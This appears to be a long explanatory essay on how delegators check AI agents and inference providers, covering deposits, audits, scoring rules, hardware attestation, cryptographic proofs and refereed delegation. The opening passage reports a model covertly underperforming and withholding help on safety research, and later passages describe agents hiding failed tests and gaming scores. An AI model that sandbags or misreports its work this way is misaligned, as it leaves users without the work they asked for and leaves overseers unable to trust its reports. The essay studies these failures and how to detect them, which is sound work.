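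OpenAI tested this with pairs of programming tasks, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为* from IT之家. The code in each pair was technically the same, but the names, comments and documentation presented it either as research on AI safety or as research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and 16% under the capability framing. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap.

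Open refusals accounted for little of the gap, which was still 5 percentage points without them. It fell to 0.75 points when OpenAI removed every attempt in which Astra expressed even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning. This suggests that the doubts contributed to the poor work, although the tasks that raised them may have differed from the others in other ways. An instruction to be careful widened the gap by half. OpenAI found no evidence of a strategy to obstruct safety research and considers excessive caution the simplest explanation.

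Whatever the cause, a delegator that saw only the results could easily conclude that the task was too hard. OpenAI could measure the missing effort because it had a matched task to compare against, which a delegator with a single real problem doesn't have.

### Dishonesty, persistence and honest error

Suppose an agent reports that it has fixed the shop's double charge, but the shop still charges some customers twice. The agent may have seen a test fail and left this out of its report. That would be dishonest under the definition of covert action that OpenAI used in its work with Apollo Research, "deliberate withholding or distortion of task-relevant information". Or the agent may have spent its whole budget on a mistaken theory about the payment server when it should have stopped and asked for help. This is misplaced persistence, though the agent's account of its work may be truthful. Or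 the agent may have run every test it had and seen them all pass, because none covered two servers handling one payment at once. That would be an honest mistake.

The repair is equally broken in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Comparing the report with the agent's log would expose the concealed failure. Limiting the number of attempts would reduce the effort wasted on persistence. Finding the honest mistake would require a better test than the agent had.

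Real cases can be hard to classify. Epoch AI's two models recognised in their reasoning that repeating the runs would falsely raise their scores, which points to dishonesty, but Owen and Bye do not rule out confusion or incoherent behaviour. The two research agents in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* more clearly show misplaced persistence, since they kept pursuing unpromising directions. In 0.25% of employees' requests about safety, Astra's reasoning contained an explicit decision to withhold help without telling the user. Its reasoning showed no such decision in most of the cases that staff noticed, so the evidence of intent in those cases is much weaker.

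### What a chain of delegates adds

An instruction can lose detail each time one agent passes it to another. Suppose the shop's owner tells agent A to refund double charges, but to ask before refunding more than $100. A tells B only to refund double charges, and B tells C to refund any customer who made two identical payments. C then refunds $300 to someone who deliberately bought two identical coats, even though each agent followed the instruction it received. If each handoff had a 95% chance of preserving the owner's meaning, four handoffs would preserve it only about 81% of the time.

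Tomašev and colleagues compare this with a problem in human organisations, where people carry out a range of orders without questioning them. An AI agent similarly goes along with almost any request that doesn't violate its safety rules. A capable delegator may also overestimate what a delegate knows, and the delegate may be too compliant to object. They propose that agents challenge an ambiguous request, or ask a person about it, even when no rule forbids the request. In the example, C could have asked whether two identical payments always meant a mistake.

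Chains also spread private information. The owner may have trusted A with customers' names and card records, but C will see them too if B forwards everything. To look for repeated payments, C needs only the amounts, the times and a code for each customer. Tomašev and colleagues note that tasks which need little context are safer to give to less trusted delegates.

The rule that B should answer to A for C's mistakes gives B a reason to choose C carefully and check its work. This matters because A may not know that C exists. Such responsibility is missing among the resellers audited by Zhang and colleagues, which get their answers from undisclosed sources. Individuals with no verifiable identity run 15 of the 17 services. Four services have already closed, and a buyer who received bad answers from one of those four would have nobody to hold responsible.

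### Audits backed by deposits

A deposit lets the delegator punish a delegate that might otherwise disappear. Suppose honest work on a task costs the delegate $1, and a cheaper model would do it for 10 cents, so cheating saves $0.90. The delegator audits 1% of tasks, chosen at random after the work is done, and keeps the delegate's deposit if it finds cheating. Cheating then costs the delegate 1% of the deposit on average, so the deposit must exceed $90 to make cheating unprofitable. The general condition is

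deposit > saving from cheating ÷ share of tasks audited.

Auditing 10% of tasks would reduce the necessary deposit to $9. But if an audit costs $1, the cost of auditing would rise from 1 cent to 10 cents per task.

The deposit has to cover each task separately. If a single deposit of $90 covered 1,000 tasks awaiting audit, the delegate could cheat on all of them, save $900 and lose only $90. Separate $90 deposits would tie up $90,000, which a small, honest delegate may not have.

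The deposit must be even larger if audits are sometimes wrong. If they had the same error rates as the program that tested the resellers, a cheat would lose the deposit in 95% of audits and an honest seller in 3%. Only the difference between these two rates discourages cheating, so the deposit would have to exceed about $98. An honest seller would lose it roughly once in 3,300 tasks and would need to charge about 3 cents more per task to cover the loss.

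The delegate must also be unable to prepare for the audit. When Hoque and colleagues fabricated reasoning to pass a program that scored its relevance, 73% of the blocks passed. When the auditor chose a different scoring program after the delegate had committed to its reasoning, at most 28% passed. If whole audits missed cheating at these rates, the deposit would have to exceed $333 in the first case and $125 in the second.

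### The verifier's dilemma

The person or program that audits the work may cut corners too. Suppose a verifier spends $1 on each check and receives the $90 deposit whenever it catches a cheat. If fewer than one task in 90 involves cheating, checking loses money on average, and the verifier would earn more by approving everything without looking. But if nobody checks, delegates can cheat safely, so cheating becomes more common. This problem is known as the verifier's dilemma.

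In this example, neither side can do better by changing its behaviour when the delegate cheats on one task in 90 and the verifier checks one in 100. A reward for catching cheating can therefore keep it down to about 1%, but can't eliminate it, because the verifier earns the reward only when there is cheating to catch.

Truebit, a system for outsourced computation that Jason Teutsch and Christian Reitwießner described in 2017, solves this by planting errors. It randomly requires a delegate to submit a wrong result and pays a jackpot to verifiers that report it. The delegate pays no penalty for a planted error, and verifiers can't tell in advance which results contain one. A verifier that approves everything will therefore miss the jackpots, even if no delegate cheats.

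If one task in 1,000 contains a planted error and a check costs $1, the jackpot has to exceed $1,000. Planted errors ensure that the verifier does the checks the delegator is paying for, but they don't make checking cheaper, because the jackpots cost more than $1 per task on average. If only a random 1% of tasks go to verifiers, the average cost falls to about a cent per task.

Truebit's tasks have definite results, so anyone who repeats a computation can recognise a planted error. Planted errors would be harder to recognise in legal advice or research. They would also have to resemble delegates' real mistakes, or verifiers could learn to look only for the planted kind.

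*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead requires verifiers to prove that they did some work. A verifier has to submit randomly chosen numbers from inside the model's computation, and loses money if they are wrong. The verifier already has the delegate's complete answer, so it can process all the tokens at once, which is much faster than generating them one at a time. *VeriLLM* puts this work at about 1% of the original computation. Checking a $1 task would cost about a cent, so the delegator could check every task, and a deposit of just over 90 cents would be enough. The protocol assumes that most verifiers in the whole network are honest, and it provides only an execution check.

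### Paying for an honest probability

A payment can also be designed so that the delegate earns the most by telling the truth. The basic tool is a scoring rule like the one Hathidara used to train a model to predict its own failures. Suppose a delegate believes that a claim is 80% likely to be true, and the delegator will later find out whether it is. The delegate reports a probability *r* and pays a penalty of (1 − *r*)² if the claim is true and *r*² if it is false. Its expected penalty is

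0.8(1 − *r*)² + 0.2*r*² = 0.16 + (*r* − 0.8)².

If a delegate that is 80% confident reports 80%, its expected penalty is 0.16. If it claims to be certain, the penalty is 0 when it is right and 1 when it is wrong, an average of 0.20. The second term in the formula is zero only when the delegate reports exactly what it believes.

In *Rational Proofs* (2012), Pablo Azar and Silvio Micali turned this idea into a way of checking computations. Suppose the shop wants to know what share of a million payments were double charges, and the true share is 2%. A delegate examines all of them and reports a share. The shop doesn't ask for a proof. It checks only one payment, chosen at random, and applies the scoring rule as if the reported share were a prediction about that payment. The chance that this payment is a double charge is 2%, so the delegate minimizes its expected penalty by reporting 2%.

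The same method works for any problem of counting how many cases pass a quick test, even when there are far too many cases for the delegator to examine. This class of problems, called #P, includes some that no known method can solve in a practical amount of time. The guarantee is weaker than the soundness of an interactive proof, because it covers only provers that try to earn as much as possible.

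However, small errors cost the delegate almost nothing. If the shop pays $1 minus the penalty, reporting 3% instead of 2% lowers the delegate's expected payment by a hundredth of a cent. If an accurate count takes $5 of computation, the delegate would do better to estimate. To make the one-point error cost $5, the shop would have to multiply both the $1 and the penalty by 50,000. A delegate that correctly reported 2% would then face a penalty of about $48,000 whenever the randomly chosen payment was a double charge, a risk few sellers would accept for a $5 job.

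### Paying for agreement

A scoring rule needs a fact to compare the report with. If the delegator cannot obtain one, it could ask several delegates and pay those that agree with the majority. This gives them a reason to predict one another's answers, which may differ from the truth.

In the earlier riddle, a model that answered immediately gave "a sugar cube", but the right answer was a coffee bean. Suppose three delegates answer it, and each earns $1 for agreeing with the majority. One has worked out the right answer but estimates an 80% chance that each of the others, independently, will answer "a sugar cube". If it answers "a coffee bean", at least one of the others must agree for it to be in the majority. The chance of that is 36%, so it earns 36 cents on average. If it answers "a sugar cube", the chance is 96%, and it earns 96 cents on average. Adding more delegates makes this worse,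 because the wrong answer becomes more likely to win.

When payment depends on agreement, delegates that make no effort can still earn the full amount by all giving the same standard reply. Agreement is much better evidence that delegates ran the requested model than that their answer is right. Honest delegates that run the same model on the same input should get nearly the same numbers, but models trained on similar data may share errors.

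### What payment can't change

Payments and deposits affect the company that runs a model, but the model has no use for money. The model's nearest equivalent is its training reward, which can go wrong in the same way as a badly designed payment. Astra's gap between safety research and other research grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. IT之家 reports that OpenAI found one of the programs grading Astra's work had, in certain tests, rated covert underperformance more favourably than open refusal or complete work. OpenAI has not established that this grader caused the behaviour. But if training rewards work that only looks satisfactory, a larger deposit from the company won't directly change how the model behaves.

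Payment also can't prevent honest mistakes, because a delegate that is already doing its best can't produce a better answer for a higher reward. Suppose a delegate sincerely believes that its answers to some kind of question are 80% likely to be right, but only half are. Under the scoring rule, its average penalty is 0.34. Reporting 50% would reduce this to 0.25, but the delegate won't do so because it doesn't know its belief is wrong. Payment can still lead a company to spend more on reasoning or a second attempt, and repeated losses can drive a weak delegate out of the market.

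Punishing wrong answers as if they were cheating can make matters worse. If the delegator audited 1% of tasks and kept the $90 deposit for any wrong answer it found, an honest delegate that was right half the time would lose an average of 45 cents per task. It would have to charge more for difficult questions or refuse them, and those are often the questions a delegator most needs help with.

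## How can a delegator tell that the requested computation was run?

Deposits and audits deter cheating only if the auditor can detect it. The auditor could repeat the whole computation, but a delegator that had enough computing power to do that every time would have little reason to delegate. Other checks take less computation. The oldest of them applies to matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a language model's computation.

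### Checking a matrix product

A matrix is a table of numbers. The schoolbook method multiplies two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, *A* and *B*, with a billion multiplications, because each of the million entries in the result is a sum of 1,000 products. In the 1970s the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds found a much cheaper way to check a claimed product *C*. The delegator makes a vector *r*, a column of 1,000 numbers, by tossing a coin to set each one to 0 or 1. It then tests whether

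*A*(*Br*) = *Cr*.

If *C* is the true product, the two sides are always equal. Multiplying a matrix by a vector takes only a million multiplications. The test does this three times (*B* by *r*, *A* by the result, and *C* by *r*), so one trial takes 3 million.

A small example shows how the test can catch an error or miss it. Let *A* have the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and *B* the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The true product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50), but the delegate reports 51 instead of 50. If *r* is (1, 1), the left side is (41, 93) and the right side is (41, 94), so the delegator catches the error. If *r* is (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43) and the delegator misses the error, because the second column, which contains it, is multiplied by zero.

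A wrong product passes a trial at most half the time. In any row with an error, the gap between the two sides is the sum of the row's errors, each multiplied by a random 0 or 1. Once all but one of these random values are set, the last one either adds a nonzero error to the sum or leaves it out, and at most one of those outcomes can make the sum zero. The chance that a wrong product passes twenty trials is therefore less than one in a million, and the trials take 60 million multiplications instead of a billion. This bound holds however clever the delegate is, as long as it has to send *C* before it learns *r*.

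However, language models write one token at a time, so each step for a single user multiplies a matrix by one vector. Freivalds' test saves nothing there, because it requires several matrix-by-vector products, and the delegator wanted to avoid computing even one. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) instead checks only a few entries of the result. If the delegator recomputes 100 randomly chosen entries out of 10,000, it does 1% of the work but misses a single wrong entry 99% of the time.

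An error-correcting code solves this problem. It turns a list of numbers into a longer list, so that changing one number in the original changes many in the longer list. The delegator encodes the claimed result and compares random entries of the encoded list with their true values. To compute those true values quickly, it needs an encoded copy of the model's matrix, which anyone can prepare once in advance. If the code spreads every error over at least a fifth of the entries, a check of 100 random entries will miss it about once in five billion attempts.

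In the Maverick system, the server computes the matrix products and the customer's machine does the remaining, much lighter steps. Merbaum and colleagues tested it on a laptop without a separate graphics processor. The laptop alone took close to an hour to generate a 128-token reply with Qwen3-32B. With Maverick, the laptop and a desktop with a 16 GB graphics processor generated tokens 81 to 270 times faster. They also generated between 7 and 33 tokens a second with Llama 4, a 400-billion-parameter model that neither machine could run alone. The server does almost no extra work, but it has to send the results of the matrix products to the customer, and the tests used a one-gigabit-per-second connection. The method also requires the model's weights, the parameters in its matrices, to be public, so it can't check a closed model such as Claude.

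Other methods ask less of the customer's machine, but each depends on an assumption of its own:

- Trusted hardware assumes that the chip's manufacturer is honest and that nobody has broken the chip's protection.
- Re-running a sample assumes that the checker has the weights and a processor able to run them.
- Opening random parts of a record of the computation assumes that a cheat can't forge a record in which most parts look right.
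- Cryptographic proof assumes only that certain mathematical problems are too hard to solve, but it takes by far the most computation.

### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a protected mode that even the machine's owner can't look into or alter. When the provider loads a program in this mode, the chip computes a fingerprint of the program and signs it with a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one for the program it ordered. If the program also checks which weights it loads, the signature covers the model as well. This process is called attestation.

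Attestation is fast, because the chip runs the model normally, and the weights can stay secret. But it relies on the hardware to protect the signing key. Wang and colleagues, who designed VeriLLM, cite attacks that infer a chip's secrets from side effects such as the time it takes to fetch data. An attacker who extracted the key could sign a false fingerprint, and the customer could not tell. Merbaum and colleagues describe the speed as practical but warn that the security may not always hold.

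Providers have their own reasons to adopt this hardware. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* presents it mainly as a way to protect model weights and users' data. If a provider adopted it for those purposes and shared the signed fingerprints, a delegator could also use them to check which computation was run.

### Why honest runs disagree

Without trusted hardware, an auditor with the same weights might rerun the request and compare replies, but two honest runs often differ because computers round numbers, and the result can depend on the order in which they add them. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100 twice, and ends with 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

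A graphics processor splits long sums among many units that work in parallel. The split depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the processor is handling, and different splits can produce slightly different rounding errors. Usually the same token still gets the highest score. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one scores higher, and the rest of the reply then changes too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that sent one prompt to Qwen3-235B 1,000 times and got 80 different replies, even though the model was set to choose the top-scoring token every time.

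An engineer can remove this variation by using the same chip, software and order of additions for every run. An auditor can then require the results to match exactly. Customers comparing several providers can't rely on exact matches, because the providers use different equipment.

### Separating noise from cheating

DiFR changes the simple comparison by having the auditor run its trusted copy of the model on the prompt and the provider's reply together, rather than generate a separate reply. At each position, the auditor checks which token the model would have chosen next, given the provider's earlier tokens. One mismatched token therefore doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

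The other change deals with deliberate randomness. Models usually choose tokens partly by chance, and most serving software does this by adding a random number to each token's score and choosing the token with the highest total. DiFR requires the provider to generate those random numbers from an agreed seed, a starting value that determines all of them, so the auditor can reproduce them exactly. In the tests, over 98% of the provider's tokens matched the auditor's.

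For the remainder, the auditor measures how far the total for the provider's token falls below the highest total. Suppose the auditor's totals are 9.42 for "refund", 9.41 for "return" and 6.10 for "cancel". If the provider's reply has "return", the shortfall is 0.01, which rounding could easily cause. If it has "cancel", the shortfall is 3.32, which rounding almost certainly couldn't cause. The auditor averages the shortfalls over many tokens and flags the provider if the average exceeds the range it recorded from honest runs on different chips.

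Karvonen and colleagues tested whether this would expose a provider that had compressed the model's weights to 4 bits each, a common way to save memory. With 300 tokens, the score separated compressed from honest runs almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.999. Smaller deviations were harder to detect when the honest runs came from different chips. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, for example, the auditor struggled to detect a provider that sampled tokens slightly more randomly than agreed, because the honest runs already differed from each other by about as much.

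A shorter sample is enough if the provider also sends fingerprints of the model's activations. In DiFR, these are a few random combinations of the thousands of activation values, and two tokens were enough to detect 4-bit compression. But matching fingerprints don't prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could have a small model write the reply, then run the large model over it to produce them. Checking the tokens against the agreed seed can detect this, since the small model's tokens would often differ from the ones the large model would have chosen.

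Honest providers can use these checks to find faults in their own services. Karvonen and colleagues mention a fault in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It prevented the model from choosing the most likely tokens, so some replies to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters.

### What re-running costs

Wang and colleagues estimated that a check in VeriLLM, whose verifiers read the finished reply all at once, takes about 1% of the original computation. That figure is probably too low, because their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and reply, but the verifier has to read both. According to Karvonen and colleagues, reading is three to five times as fast as writing in practice, so a check would take between a fifth and a third as much computing time as writing the reply. Anthropic's prices are consistent with this, since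 it charges a fifth as much for an input token as for an output token.

If so, checking a $1 task would cost at least 20 cents instead of one cent, so a delegator would do better to check a random sample of replies. Re-running one reply in 20 would bring the average cost of checking back to between 1% and 2% of the cost of the original computation.

### Commitments and hash trees

An auditor that checks only a sample of a provider's records needs to know that the provider can't alter them without being detected after learning which ones the auditor picked. A commitment provides this assurance using a hash function, a program that turns any data into a short fingerprint, often 32 bytes long. Changing a single character changes the fingerprint completely, and nobody knows a practical way to find two pieces of data with the same fingerprint. If the provider sends the fingerprint first and the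 data later, the auditor can recompute the fingerprint to check whether the data has changed.

To check one item this way, the auditor would need all the data. A hash tree, also called a Merkle tree, avoids that. For four numbers, *x*₁ to *x*₄, the provider computes a fingerprint of each, then a fingerprint of the first two fingerprints joined together and another of the last two. It then joins those two results and computes their fingerprint, called the root. At first, the provider sends only the root. If the auditor later asks for *x*₃, the provider sends it along with the fingerprint of *x*₄ and the joint fingerprint of *x*₁ and *x*₂. The auditor can then recompute the root and compare it with the one it already has.

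Each doubling of the data adds only one fingerprint to the reply. For about a million numbers, the provider sends 20 fingerprints, or 640 bytes. The same method can commit a provider to a model's weights. For an open model, anyone can compute the root from the published files and check that it matches the root for the model on sale.

### Opening random parts of the record

A model's trace is the complete list of numbers it computes from the prompt to the output. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, the provider commits to the trace with a hash tree. The client then picks one of the output values at random and asks for every value in the layer below that fed into it. The client multiplies these values by the committed weights, adds up the results, applies the model's fixed function and checks that this gives the same output value. It then picks one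 of the values it received and checks it in the same way, repeating this until it reaches the input, which it already knows.

The researchers rejected a simpler test, which would check isolated values from anywhere in the trace, because in their experiments the traces of two different models usually diverged only in the late layers. A check in an early layer would therefore pass even if the final output was wrong.

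This method takes milliseconds where a full cryptographic proof took minutes, but its guarantee is narrower. The guarantee covers only the case where the provider ran a model that behaves substantially differently from the one requested. The evidence that the method catches arbitrary forged traces is experimental. The researchers' attempted forgeries on an image classifier and on Llama-2-7B all failed, but no theorem rules out a better forgery. The client also sees some of the model's weights and activations, which the owner of a closed model would not accept.

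*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) arranges the trace in a tree that uses polynomials instead of hash functions, which keeps the proofs short. It also concentrates its checks on the layers that matter most to the output. On LLaMA2, it added 0.97% to the provider's time. The verifier needed no graphics processor, and its work took 0.12% as long as running the model. A trusted party has to create the system's public parameters and keep the values used to generate them secret. The verifier can still miss a wrong output, with a probability that depends on which parts of the trace it samples.

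### The sumcheck protocol

A cryptographic proof covers every step of the computation, including steps the verifier never looks at. Many of these proofs use the sumcheck protocol, which lets a verifier check a sum with an enormous number of terms without adding them up itself.

For example, the prover might claim that the values of *g*(*x*, *y*) = *x* + 2*xy* add up to 4 when *x* and *y* each take the values 0 and 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the claim is true. The verifier could check this by computing all four, but in this example it can compute *g* only once.

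1. The prover adds up the two values of *y* but leaves *x* open. This gives *g*(*x*, 0) + *g*(*x*, 1) = 4*x*, which it sends to the verifier.
2. The verifier puts in *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 and gets 0 + 4 = 4, as claimed. It then picks a random number, 5, and sends it to the prover. At *x* = 5 the formula gives 20, so the prover now has to show that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 20.
3. The prover sends *g*(5, *y*) = 5 + 10*y*.
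4. The verifier puts in *y* = 0 and *y* = 1 and gets 5 + 15 = 20, as required. It picks another random number, 3, at which the formula gives 35.
5. The verifier computes *g*(5, 3) = 5 + 30 = 35 itself. The numbers agree, so it accepts.

Now suppose the prover claims that the sum is 6. It can't send 4*x*, because the values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, so it might send 6*x*. The lines 6*x* and 4*x* meet only at *x* = 0. At the random point 5 they give 30 and 20, so the prover has to defend another false claim, that *g*(5, 0) + *g*(5, 1) = 30. It might send 10 + 10*y*, which adds up to 30. At *y* = 3 this gives 40, but the verifier computes *g*(5, 3) = 35 and rejects.

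The prover can avoid detection of a false claim only if a random number falls where the false line crosses the true one. Practical systems work with remainders after division by a large prime, which keeps the numbers small and gives the verifier a fixed range to choose from. If that range had about two billion values, a false claim in this example would pass both rounds at most about once in a billion attempts.

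The protocol saves more work as the number of variables grows. With 30 variables that can each be 0 or 1, the sum has over a billion terms, but the protocol needs only 30 rounds and one evaluation of the function.

### From a sum to a language model

Each entry in a matrix product is a sum, so the verifier can use sumcheck on it. If the sum has 1,024 terms, ten binary digits are enough to number them, and each digit becomes a variable like *x* or *y*. The verifier extends the whole matrix to a polynomial that accepts inputs other than 0 and 1, just as *g* could accept 5. It then checks that polynomial at one random point instead of checking the entries one by one.

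At the end of a sumcheck, the verifier has to evaluate the function once. For a layer of a model, it needs one value of the polynomial for the weights and one value of the polynomial for the layer's input. The prover supplies the weight value and proves that it matches the committed weights. The input value is a claim about the previous layer's output, so the verifier checks it with another sumcheck on that layer. The verifier works backwards this way until it reaches the prompt, which it knows. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing Utilizing Low-degree Polynomials* (Wang, 2025) presents this layered method as the GKR protocol, named after Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum. According to the survey, sumcheck alone can require an impractical amount of work from an honest prover in general computations, and GKR removes that obstacle.

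For steps in a model that aren't sums of products, the prover shows that each pair of input and output appears in a public table. The prover can also produce the whole proof without exchanging messages with the verifier. Instead of receiving random challenges from the verifier, it computes each challenge as the hash of all its messages so far. It therefore can't choose the challenges to suit itself, and anyone can check the finished proof later.

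Rounding is a problem here too, because these proofs work with whole numbers. *Sable* replaces the model with an integer-only version, which the provider has to serve. On ordinary text, the integer version of Qwen2.5-32B favoured the same next token as the original at only 86.3% of positions. The loss seems smaller on tasks. For two Qwen3 models, scores on a general knowledge exam and a set of school mathematics problems stayed within 1.7 percentage points of the originals. Song instead proposes bounds on the rounding at each step, which would let a provider keep its ordinary arithmetic. In Song's tests on five models, no honest calculation fell outside these bounds.

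### What the checks cost

In 2024 the proof system zkLLM needed 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters, after 986 seconds of preparation. Karvonen and colleagues cite an estimate that proving a 2,000-token reply at that rate would take 18 days.

Proofs have since become much faster. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which its researchers built with colleagues at EPFL, MIT and StarkWare. It proves replies from Llama 4 on one H100 graphics processor and keeps the weights secret. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports a speed of about 110 tokens a second, but most of those are tokens that the model reads rather than writes. According to *Sable*, a FlashProve proof normally covers a single new token after a window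 of 1,024. At 110 tokens a second, each window takes about nine seconds, so proving a 100-token reply one token at a time would take about 15 minutes. An optional setting checks all the tokens of a stored reply, but by a looser standard.

| System | Model | Prover time | Verifier time | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | 803 s per pass | A few seconds | Cryptographic, weights stay secret |
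| TensorCommitments | LLaMA2, 7 billion or more | 0.97% extra | 0.12% of inference time | Statistical, on sampled layers |
| VeriLLM | Any that verifiers can run | Little extra | 1% of inference by its own estimate, probably 20% or more | Needs an honest majority of verifiers |
| Maverick | Llama 4, 400 billion | Almost none extra | Checks while generating 7 to 33 tokens a second | Covers all delegated matrix products, with a tiny chance of error |
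| FlashProve | Llama 4, 400 billion | 59 s for one new token, or about 9 s each in a batch | 17 to 21 s | Cryptographic, weights stay secret |
| Sable | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 92.5 s for 4,096 tokens | 19 s | Cryptographic, for open weights |

A Sable proof covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which the reply stops. For 4,096 tokens, it costs 6.4 cents and takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model. FlashProve's overhead is about 72 times, rising to 94 times at the heaviest load. These ratios aren't directly comparable, because Sable's baseline is its own software for the integer model, while Anthropic measured against vLLM, a widely used and highly optimized program. Sable's proofs are also larger, at 135 MiB for the 4,096-token request against 18.8 MB for FlashProve. Each Sable proof reveals a little about the weights, so a closed model's weights would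 leak after about 20,000 proofs.

Other new systems may be even faster. Attestable reports between 53 and 77 tokens a second on a different model, but Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026) notes that the company has not published its code. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* adds that the company labels the results as alpha. Song's verifier checks an 8 MiB proof in about 10 milliseconds, so checking would take the customer almost no computation, though the prover would still have to do the demanding part.

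A delegator needs proofs of only some replies. If the provider has to prove a random 1% of them after sending them, a proving overhead of 41 to 50 times adds only 41% to 50% to the average computation per reply. Re-running the same 1% would add less than half a percent, so for an open model, proof is hard to justify unless the delegator can't find anyone it trusts to do the re-running. The owner of a closed model won't give customers the weights they would need to re-run it, or reveal parts of the weights in a trace, so customers have to rely on trusted hardware, an auditor to whom the owner entrusts the weights, or a proof that keeps the weights secret.

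Even a mathematically sound system depends on its software. Anthropic's team used the proof assistant Lean to prove that FlashProve's protocol is sound and to write a slow verifier that accepts only what the theorem covers. The fast verifier, which customers would normally use, isn't covered by the proof, although the two verifiers agreed on every test. According to Help Net Security, the team doesn't guarantee that the paper, the Lean version and the working code describe exactly the same system, so someone has to compare them by hand.

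### What a valid proof leaves open

A proof ties a reply to the weights that the provider committed to, but if those weights are secret, the customer may know very little about them. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) shows that a provider could commit to a nominally huge model that behaves exactly like a much smaller one. The provider could then run the small model, with less computation, and still produce valid proofs for the large one, because the committed weights do give that reply. The customer therefore shouldn't treat the proofs as evidence of the model's size or of the work behind the reply.

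Public weights prevent this because anyone can inspect them. If the weights are secret, an outside evaluator could test the committed model and publish its scores next to the commitment. Customers could then use proofs to confirm that they are getting the same model. Anthropic lists this arrangement among the uses of FlashProve. A hollow model is much less of a risk to a customer who pays for those scores rather than for a number of parameters.

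Proofs also differ in how much of the request they cover. A provider that cut a reply short could still get a valid FlashProve proof for the shorter text, whereas Sable also proves that the model stopped where it should. A provider could also pad a bill with the hidden instruction to reason at length described earlier, and any proof that treated that instruction as part of the prompt would still be valid. Song's design aims to cover hidden instructions and the reasoning budget without revealing them, but the customer would still need to know what the provider had promised about both.

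Like any execution check, a proof doesn't show whether the answer is correct. If Qwen2.5-32B gave the shop's agent an incorrect answer, that two servers could never handle the same payment at once, a six-cent Sable proof would confirm only that the model produced that answer.

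## What does a second, competing provider add?

A delegator that can't re-run a job and doesn't want to pay for a proof can buy the same job from two providers. If their results match, it accepts them. If they differ, at least one provider is wrong, and the delegator needs to find out which with little computation. *Practical delegation of computation using multiple servers* (Canetti, Riva and Rothblum, 2011) describes a way to do this, now known as refereed delegation. It gives the right result if even one provider is honest, whereas a majority vote among more providers fails when most of them are dishonest. The delegator re-runs only a tiny part of the job.

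### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose the shop wants an exact count of the double charges among 1,048,576 payments. It gives two providers the same program, which looks at one payment per step and adds 1 to a running count whenever it finds a double charge. One provider reports 20,971 and the other 20,970. The shop's agent acts as referee and asks both for their count at the halfway point, then keeps halving the stretch in which the disagreement must begin. If the counts differ from payment 700,000 onwards, the first four questions go as follows:

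| Payments processed | Do the counts match? | The disagreement begins between |
|---|---|---|
| 524,288 | Yes | 524,288 and 1,048,576 |
| 786,432 | No | 524,288 and 786,432 |
| 655,360 | Yes | 655,360 and 786,432 |
| 720,896 | No | 655,360 and 720,896 |

Since 1,048,576 is 2²⁰, the stretch shrinks to a single step after 20 halvings. The providers agree on the count after 699,999 payments and disagree after 700,000. The referee checks payment 700,000 to see which provider is right. A program with a trillion steps would need 40 halvings.

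In most programs, the state after each step is everything in the computer's memory, which is too much to send, so the providers send a fingerprint of it and reveal only the parts that the disputed step uses. Canetti, Riva and Rothblum built a prototype, Quin, for ordinary Windows programs. *Refereed delegation of computation* (2013), the later journal article, reports that Quin ran efficiently on commercial cloud servers.

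### Why one honest provider is enough

The proof takes four steps:

1. The providers agree at the start, because both begin with the delegator's input, and they disagree at the end.
2. Every halving tests a point between one where they agree and one where they disagree. Whatever they answer, an agreed point still comes before a disputed one, and after the last halving the two are one step apart.
3. The honest provider's state at the agreed point is correct. The other provider has given the same state, so the referee can rely on it.
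4. The referee runs the next step from that state. The result matches the honest provider's claim and not the other's.

The dishonest provider gains nothing by inventing answers as it goes along, because that only changes which step is disputed. It could avoid losing the dispute only by finding two states with the same fingerprint, which is impractical.

The number of dishonest providers doesn't matter. If nine out of ten report the same false count, the referee can treat them as one side, and a single dispute rules out all nine. Van den Hooff, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2014) point out in *VerSum* that this works even if the nine cooperate and the client doesn't know in advance which provider is honest. They expect clients to choose only providers that seem trustworthy, so the second provider is mainly a safeguard in case the first is hacked or coerced.

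### From programs to neural networks

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) adapts the method to training and running neural networks. Eight of its nine authors work at Gensyn AI, which sells such services and so has an interest in a low estimate of the overhead.

Training is a long series of steps, each of which adjusts the model's weights slightly. The state after a step consists of the weights and the optimizer's records, which determine the size of the next adjustment. Fingerprinting this state for Llama-8B takes about 15 seconds on an Apple M3 chip, so providers can't reasonably do it after every step. In Verde, providers save a limited number of checkpoints, such as 20, and fingerprint states between them only if there is a dispute.

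Suppose training takes 160,000 steps. With 20 checkpoints, the referee can narrow the dispute to 8,000 steps. The providers re-run those and save 20 new checkpoints, which narrows it to 400 steps. They re-run the 400 to narrow it to 20, then re-run the 20 to find the single step where they part. In total, each provider repeats 8,420 steps, or 5.3% of the training. Longer training adds more levels, but the total never exceeds

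1/20 + 1/20² + 1/20³ + … = 1/19,

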